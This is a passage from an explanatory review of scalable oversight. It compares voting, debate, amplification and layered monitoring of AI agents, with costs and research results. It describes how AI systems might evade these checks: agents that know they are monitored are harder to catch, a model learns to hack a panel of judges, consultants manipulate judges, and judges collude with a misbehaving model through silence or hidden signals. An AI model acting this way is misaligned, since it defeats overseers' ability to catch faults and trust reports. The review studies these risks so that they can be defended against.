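The best result for voting comes from a task with many easy steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, and a model that makes a mistake on 1% of moves would typically go wrong after about 100.

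MAKER called GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, separately for each move. Each prompt contained only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated the call for each move until one answer had k more votes than any other, a rule known as first-to-ahead-by-k.

If there is only one plausible wrong answer, this rule picks the right one with probability

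pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

This is because every sequence of votes that the right answer wins can be paired with one in which each vote is flipped and the wrong answer wins. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the flipped one. When p is 99%, the odds of getting a step right are 99 to 1 with a single vote, 9,801 to 1 with a lead of two and 970,299 to 1 with a lead of three.

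Raising the required lead, k, by one vote therefore makes mistakes about 99 times rarer. The task can then be about 99 times longer with the same chance of finishing without an error, so k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of getting every step right.

| Steps in the task | p = 99% | p = 90% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
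| 1 million | 4 | 8 | 42 |
| 1 billion | 6 | 11 | 59 |

The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1). For a task of a million steps, that is about four votes per step when p is 99% and 210 when p is 60%.

The voting works because the task is split into single moves. If each call produced 1,000 moves with a 1% chance of error on each, only about one answer in 23,000 would be completely right, so a vote would almost never include two matching right answers.

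In the actual run, GPT-4.1-mini made a mistake on roughly one move in 1,000, and a lead of three votes was enough for MAKER to complete the puzzle without an error. MAKER also discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted. Such answers were more often wrong, and discarding them reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

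This is encouraging for amplification, where errors multiply through a tree of subquestions. Suppose assistants voted on every answer in the five-level tree described earlier until one option led by three votes. If each vote had a 1% chance of error and mistakes were independent, the whole tree would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with almost never without voting.

But the researchers gave MAKER the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and a short program could have solved the puzzle. In amplification, working out how to split the question may be most of the difficulty. Meyerson and colleagues had models split up the multiplication of large numbers themselves, with a vote on each proposed split, and report promising early results.

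### Steps where more votes make things worse

Voting did much worse on a far shorter puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, where red and blue checkers in a single row must swap sides by sliding and jumping. With 12 checkers on each side, this takes 168 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made each move in a separate call, and a move needed a three-vote lead to be accepted. The model solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 checkers on each side but only 16% with 12.

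The model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. It typically lost count in a long row of red checkers and left one out. If a model is right 40% of the time on a move, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. o4-mini had no such moves in Towers of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, where it was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move.

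Pushkin and Abbé's solution, called LEAD, gives the model more context when its votes disagree. The model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the system chooses the current move by a vote across these plans. This works because the model sometimes gets a hard move right when it reaches that move partway through a plan. LEAD raised the success rate to 100% with 11 checkers on each side and to 56% with 12, using about four times as many tokens as voting on single moves.

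LEAD plans ahead only if the first votes disagree, so it can miss a wrong move when the votes for it are unanimous. This happened often enough in the hardest puzzles that the researchers raised the number of first votes to 70 for two of the models.

The hard moves were largely different for each model, so a panel of different models might have done better, though Pushkin and Abbé did not test one. By contrast, Kohli's judges from different developers made many of the same mistakes. Errors in copying a position may depend more on the particular model than errors in judging meaning do.

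### Voting after a discussion

In debate, taking several votes from the judge gives a steadier verdict. Google DeepMind's training experiment sampled its judge eight times per solution, which smooths out random variation in the reward. Repeated sampling does not help if the solver has found an argument that the judge nearly always accepts.

Researchers also use the name "multi-agent debate" for a different method. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then usually vote. Nobody assigns them opposing sides or rewards them for exposing a flaw, and there is no separate judge. Results for this method therefore provide little evidence about whether debate helps a weaker judge.

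*Debate or Vote* (2025) found that a majority vote without any discussion accounted for most of the gains from debate among models. Across seven benchmarks, such a vote raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 72.1% to 76.9%. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), adding models improved performance, but adding rounds of discussion before the vote lowered it.

Discussion can also spread mistakes. When Laddha and colleagues let small judges discuss their verdicts, even the best group in each set-up did 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points worse than its strongest member alone. They suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives models little to discuss, so a confidently wrong judge can persuade one that was right.

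*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theories of such discussions. In Choi and colleagues' theory, discussion doesn't change accuracy on average. Roughly speaking, models move towards each answer in proportion to its popularity, so if three out of five start out correct, the expected share of correct answers stays at 60%. In Hu and colleagues' theory, models can learn about the question from one another's answers, and under certain conditions they end up more accurate than an initial vote.

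A weak model might learn more from a much stronger partner. When Yang and colleagues paired the smallest Qwen3 judge with far better ones, accuracy rose by around 30 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But their software silently recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from discussion.

Combining what several judges found can work better than counting their votes. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b looked for faulty steps in solutions to competition maths problems. A further model call either checked and merged their findings or moderated a discussion among them. A single copy did worse than Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the jury beat all three of these models, by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of the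 cost of Opus.

The gain came mostly from finding more of the real faults. When one juror points out a step that the others overlooked, they can check it, whereas a majority vote would have discarded that juror's finding. Even so, GPT-5.4 working alone scored 83.9 on this test, ten points more than Opus, so a better single judge was also a strong option.

### Does a wider capability gap produce more shared mistakes?

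Voting removes mistakes that vary from one judge or attempt to the next, as long as the right answer is still the most common one, but it can't remove mistakes that most of the judges make. A wider capability gap probably produces more of these shared mistakes, mainly because the overseer faces more questions it is likely to get wrong.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a system that asks a model the same question eight times. When all eight answers agreed, they were wrong 13.4% of the time on a standard set of medical exam questions and 79.0% of the time on expert-level ones. The study compared easier and harder questions for the same model, but overseeing a more capable system would mean facing more of the harder ones.

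*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, after correcting for how often each model was right. Shared mistakes can still become far more common on harder questions, even if the correlation between judges' mistakes stays the same. For example, if that correlation is 0.5, two judges will both accept 5.5% of false claims when each accepts 10% of them, and 48% when each accepts 60%.

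More capable judges would make fewer mistakes, but they might share a larger proportion of them. Both *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, a majority vote among the best available models will improve less and less on the judgment of the best one.

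Training against a panel could make this worse, because a model can learn to hack a panel of judges just as it can a single judge. It gains much more from an argument that fools four judges in five than from one that fools only one, so training would favour arguments that exploit mistakes the judges share.

Developers can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues separately asked two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But the check misses the mistake when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Depending on how the researchers read the models' verdicts, the check caught between 5% and 78% of shared mistakes.

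Another test is to challenge a unanimous answer. In the medical study, the system searched for evidence against its own answer and then asked the model again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. The challenge serves the purpose of a debate opponent and helps identify doubtful cases, but most wrong answers didn't change. To check the billing change, five reviewers who have never worked on simultaneous payments would need help from someone who has, or a test that sends two payments at once.

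## How do the three approaches compare on the same task, and can they be combined?

For a task with a million steps, monitoring probably needs the least computing power and the most human time, while debate needs far more computing power and very little human time. Amplification needs most of its human time during the model's training. Nobody has run all three on the same task, so this comparison mixes theorems, small experiments and guesses. The approaches can also work together. For instance, monitors that use little computing power could read everything, with debate reserved for what they flag.

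### The cost of checking a million steps

Suppose an AI agent spends weeks rebuilding a company's payment software and leaves a record of a million steps. A person who spent 30 seconds on each step would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. The estimates below use the same invented prices as the layered filter described earlier: a tenth of a cent for a cheap model to read one step, ten cents for a strong model to read or write one, and $10 for ten minutes of a person's time.

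If each level of the filter also flags the same share as before, the cheap monitor reads a million steps, a stronger one reads 50,000 and people read 2,000. Running the models costs $6,000, and the human review takes 333 hours.

In a fully written-out debate, the defender writes a million steps and the challenger checks them. Both must be about as capable as the agent, so their work costs $200,000. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' logarithmic bound, the judge reads only 23 bits, but might need an hour to decide whether the disputed step is right.

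For amplification, splitting every question into four for ten levels produces just over a million small questions and requires about 1.4 million answers in all, at a cost of $140,000. A distilled model would answer directly, but having it read the work would still cost $100,000. People would already have spent time showing the model how to split questions and combine answers. The toy problems of 2018 took up to 24,000 such decisions, or 400 hours at a minute each. Spread over 1,000 later tasks, that is 24 minutes per task.

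Taking a vote can improve each approach if the voters make different mistakes. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* describes 12 monitors built from GPT-4.1-mini with different prompts and extra training. The monitors looked for code that, much like the billing change, passes standard tests but fails on specially chosen inputs. The best group of three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three identical ones.

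| Approach | Computing | Human judges | Human work if the task is ten times longer | Votes | What fails first as the gap widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $6,000 (estimate) | 2,000 flagged steps, taking 333 hours (estimate) | Ten times as much, unless false alarm rates fall (estimate) | Three different monitors gain 2.4 times as much as three identical ones (measurement) | The cheap monitor passes faults it can't recognise (estimate) |
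| Debate | $200,000 (estimate) | 23 bits (theorem), taking about an hour (estimate) | Three or four more bits (theorem) | Groups of three people are right 62.5% to 65.3% of the time (measurement) | The judge gets the disputed step wrong (estimate) |
| Amplification | $140,000, or $100,000 after distillation (estimate) | Up to 24,000 decisions in training (measurement on toy problems), taking 400 hours (estimate) | Unknown, but the tree needs two more levels (estimate) | With a four-vote lead on every answer, the whole tree is right 98.6% of the time if each vote is 99% reliable and mistakes are independent (theorem) | People split the question badly (estimate) |

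For all three approaches, computing costs grow in proportion to the length of the work, so a longer task would not change which is cheapest to run. Lower computing prices would matter more. If they fell tenfold, the debate would cost about $20,000 in total and monitoring about $20,600, nearly all of it to pay people.

The 23 bits apply only when the disputed step has a definite answer. If it depends on human opinion, the best-known protocol can require millions of judgements.

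The last column is the least certain because it assumes that the weak points described earlier will fail first. Amplification may have another weak point. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that even a good split may leave some parts that are matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much one experiment should count in an argument that a model is safe. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

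One recent method needs few human judgements and no honest debater. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, the verifier saves a snapshot of the model and restores it before each question, so the model's answer can't depend on the other questions. In tests on computations that consulted a judge between 256 and 67 million times, the verifier needed a median of about 76 judgements. But the method works only for robust arguments, where the result is wrong only if a sizeable share of the judgements are wrong. If that share is at least 10%, 44 random checks will find a wrong judgement 99% of the time. If one bad step in a million is enough to make the result wrong, as with the payment fault, random checks are nearly useless, whereas a challenger in a debate could identify the step directly.

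### No single best way to monitor

*No One Monitor Fits All*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, compared debate with other ways of monitoring agents. Five models each used five strategies on two types of task. The strategies included interrogation, where the monitor asks questions, and "blind" debate, where the judge sees the debaters' arguments but not the agent's transcript.

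No strategy was best in every case. GPT-5 did well by just reading the transcript, while blind debate raised GPT-4o's score by 0.31. The score is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1, so GPT-4o scored at most 0.69 without debate.

The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained less than stronger models whatever strategy it used. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, which needs methods that help weak overseers most. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. A monitor that combined hierarchical and sequential designs consistently beat standard ones and let weaker models monitor stronger agents. But agents that knew about the monitoring were much harder to catch, and telling the monitor more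 about what to expect helped less than the researchers had thought it would.

Blind debate had the highest average score in the workshop study, partly because an agent's reasoning could mislead judges on the reward-hacking tasks. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* similarly reports that current monitors often do better when they see less of an agent's reasoning and actions. But OpenAI's researchers had found that access to reasoning helped their monitors, so a developer should probably test whether it helps for each monitor and type of task.

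Interrogation can also change what an agent does. In *Interactive Monitoring*, intensive questioning cut completion of the forbidden side task from 46.0% to 20.7%.

### Rewarding truth over persuasion

Experiments on debate usually measure how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that a protocol can score well on this measure without providing any oversight. A judge that believes whatever the AI says would be right most of the time on easy questions, because current models usually choose the right answer to them, but it would also believe a model that lied.

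They instead measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. If the judge gives probability p₁ to the true answer after hearing an AI argue for it, and probability p₂ to the false answer after hearing an AI argue for that one, the agent score difference is

log(p₁) − log(p₂).

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives a score of zero.

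Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues based their published results on a related rule that avoids infinite scores. The score under this rule is 2(p₁ − p₂), so half of it is the truthful AI's lead in probability.

| Protocol | Score | Truthful AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

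Debate scored highest, but only seven to nine points above the judge working alone. Consultancy did far worse than giving the judge a single argument, although the main difference was that in consultancy the judge could ask questions. This suggests that the consultant used its replies to manipulate the judge.

The experiment used only 100 school maths problems and one judge, GPT-4o-mini. The AIs lied because the researchers told them to, and a model pursuing its own goals might lie more skilfully. The scores are averages, so they could hide a rare but disastrous lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should look at a protocol's worst scores.

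### Cooperation instead of debate

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with disagreement resolution, a more cooperative protocol, on expert-level exam questions. Two AIs start with different answers, one of them right. In debate, each must defend its own answer to the end. In disagreement resolution, they look for the specific point on which they disagree, and either can adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge was right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate, about what it would have scored in debate by picking one of the two answers at random.

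However, the protocol assumes that both AIs reason reliably and follow instructions. When they agree, the judge will normally accept their answer, so the outcome depends mostly on the AIs. That is an advantage if they are honest, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat either protocol. Their result therefore seems more relevant to getting good advice from trusted models than to supervising untrusted ones.

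### What is missing from these comparisons

None of these studies included amplification, and no other study seems to have compared all three approaches on the same task. Researchers also haven't published a comparison that gives each approach the same amount of human time and computing power, or one that steadily lengthens the task to see which approach fails first.

Equal budgets would matter because costs vary. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the costs of several ways of using AI judges differed by orders of magnitude. Only pairwise judging generally became more accurate with more spending. Averaging three judges' predictions was usually about as accurate as using one well-chosen judge, though it cut errors substantially on two sets of maths questions.

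### Debate for flagged cases

In the million-step example, the filter leaves 2,000 steps for people to review. If each side of a debate had to process 20 steps' worth of text per case, debating all 2,000 would cost $8,000, compared with $200,000 for debating everything. A single critique would cost half as much, and it worked as well as a full debate in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. If the critiques let a weaker model safely dismiss half the cases, people would save 167 hours, worth $10,000, for $4,000 of computing.

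The savings come with more missed faults. If the filter catches 86% of real faults and the critique stage keeps 90% of those, people see only 77% of all real faults.

Having people review only flagged cases seems to be a good use of their time. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, this approach raised the catch rate by 15% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

A company that adds stages needs to test all of them together. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned AI might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged transcripts get past later filters and reach a person, so outsiders can't tell how well the whole process works.

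### Google DeepMind's plan

The plan Shah and colleagues published in 2025 uses debate and similar methods, which they call amplified oversight, mainly in training. Amplified oversight produces careful judgements of a model's answers, but running it on every answer would take too many resources. An AI judge that needs fewer resources therefore handles most answers and sends those it is unsure about to amplified oversight.

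The second line of defence is for cases where training may have failed, so the company treats the model as untrusted. Monitors that are cheap to run check the model's actions and escalate the most suspicious or unclear cases to more expensive monitors, which can include a debate. The company can then audit the case or replace the action with one from a more trusted model. It can also have the same model try several times and use the least suspicious attempt. If every attempt looks suspicious, the company has more reason to investigate.

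The judges and monitors might themselves be misaligned. For training, Shah and colleagues suggest using the previous generation of AI, which developers have already aligned, to judge the next one. Developers can also slightly alter real transcripts to create known faults, then check that the judge reports them. To protect a misbehaving model, a judge would have to stay silent about almost all of its bad actions, since reporting even half of them would probably expose the model. Paraphrasing the model's output before the judge reads it could remove hidden signals between the two.

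Shah and colleagues want monitoring to use different techniques from training, because monitors are meant to catch what training missed. Kenton and colleagues suggest training a model through debate, then sometimes running a full debate on its work once it is in use, which fits less well with this advice. Training first should make the debaters less likely to collude. But if neither debater could recognise a certain kind of fault during training, they will probably miss it again later. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers this problem of shared failures for alignment methods in general.

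### How far can these methods reach?

Proponents expect oversight to improve along with the models that assist it. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to train the next generation of AI systems with rewards supplied by current ones. They suspect that a model trained long enough against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless something counteracts this, and they hope debate can. Unlike a fixed judge, a critic trained alongside the model it criticises can keep improving.

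Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that debate and amplification can scale to arbitrarily powerful models. He still thinks the research is worthwhile and is fairly optimistic that it can help people oversee AI systems somewhat smarter than themselves. He would aim it at systems whose general ability is roughly human-level or somewhat greater, even if they are far better than people in some narrower fields. He wants to control such systems, get useful safety research out of them, and make it safer to eventually rely on them. He particularly wants tests in which AIs actively try to subvert the oversight.

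Another researcher, replying to Greenblatt, shared his doubts about using weaker AIs to oversee stronger ones, but thought that methods for drawing out what a strong model knows might scale much further. The researcher thought some form of debate might too, given substantial new ideas.

The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Google DeepMind's plan is for systems at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and Shah and colleagues say it does not need to work for arbitrarily capable AI. They assume that general capabilities will improve without large sudden jumps, which would let developers test each approach on one generation of AI before relying on it for the next. They leave some risks from superintelligence to future work.

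For much more powerful systems, the evidence so far supports Greenblatt's caution. The estimated success of nested oversight falls as the capability gap widens, and the weakest monitor in the workshop study gained the least from better strategies. The theorems about debate give more reason for hope, but they assume that the judge can settle the last step. More capable debaters may reduce more disputes to steps that a person can check, but if a dispute depends on something that only the models understand, they won't help the judge decide who is right.
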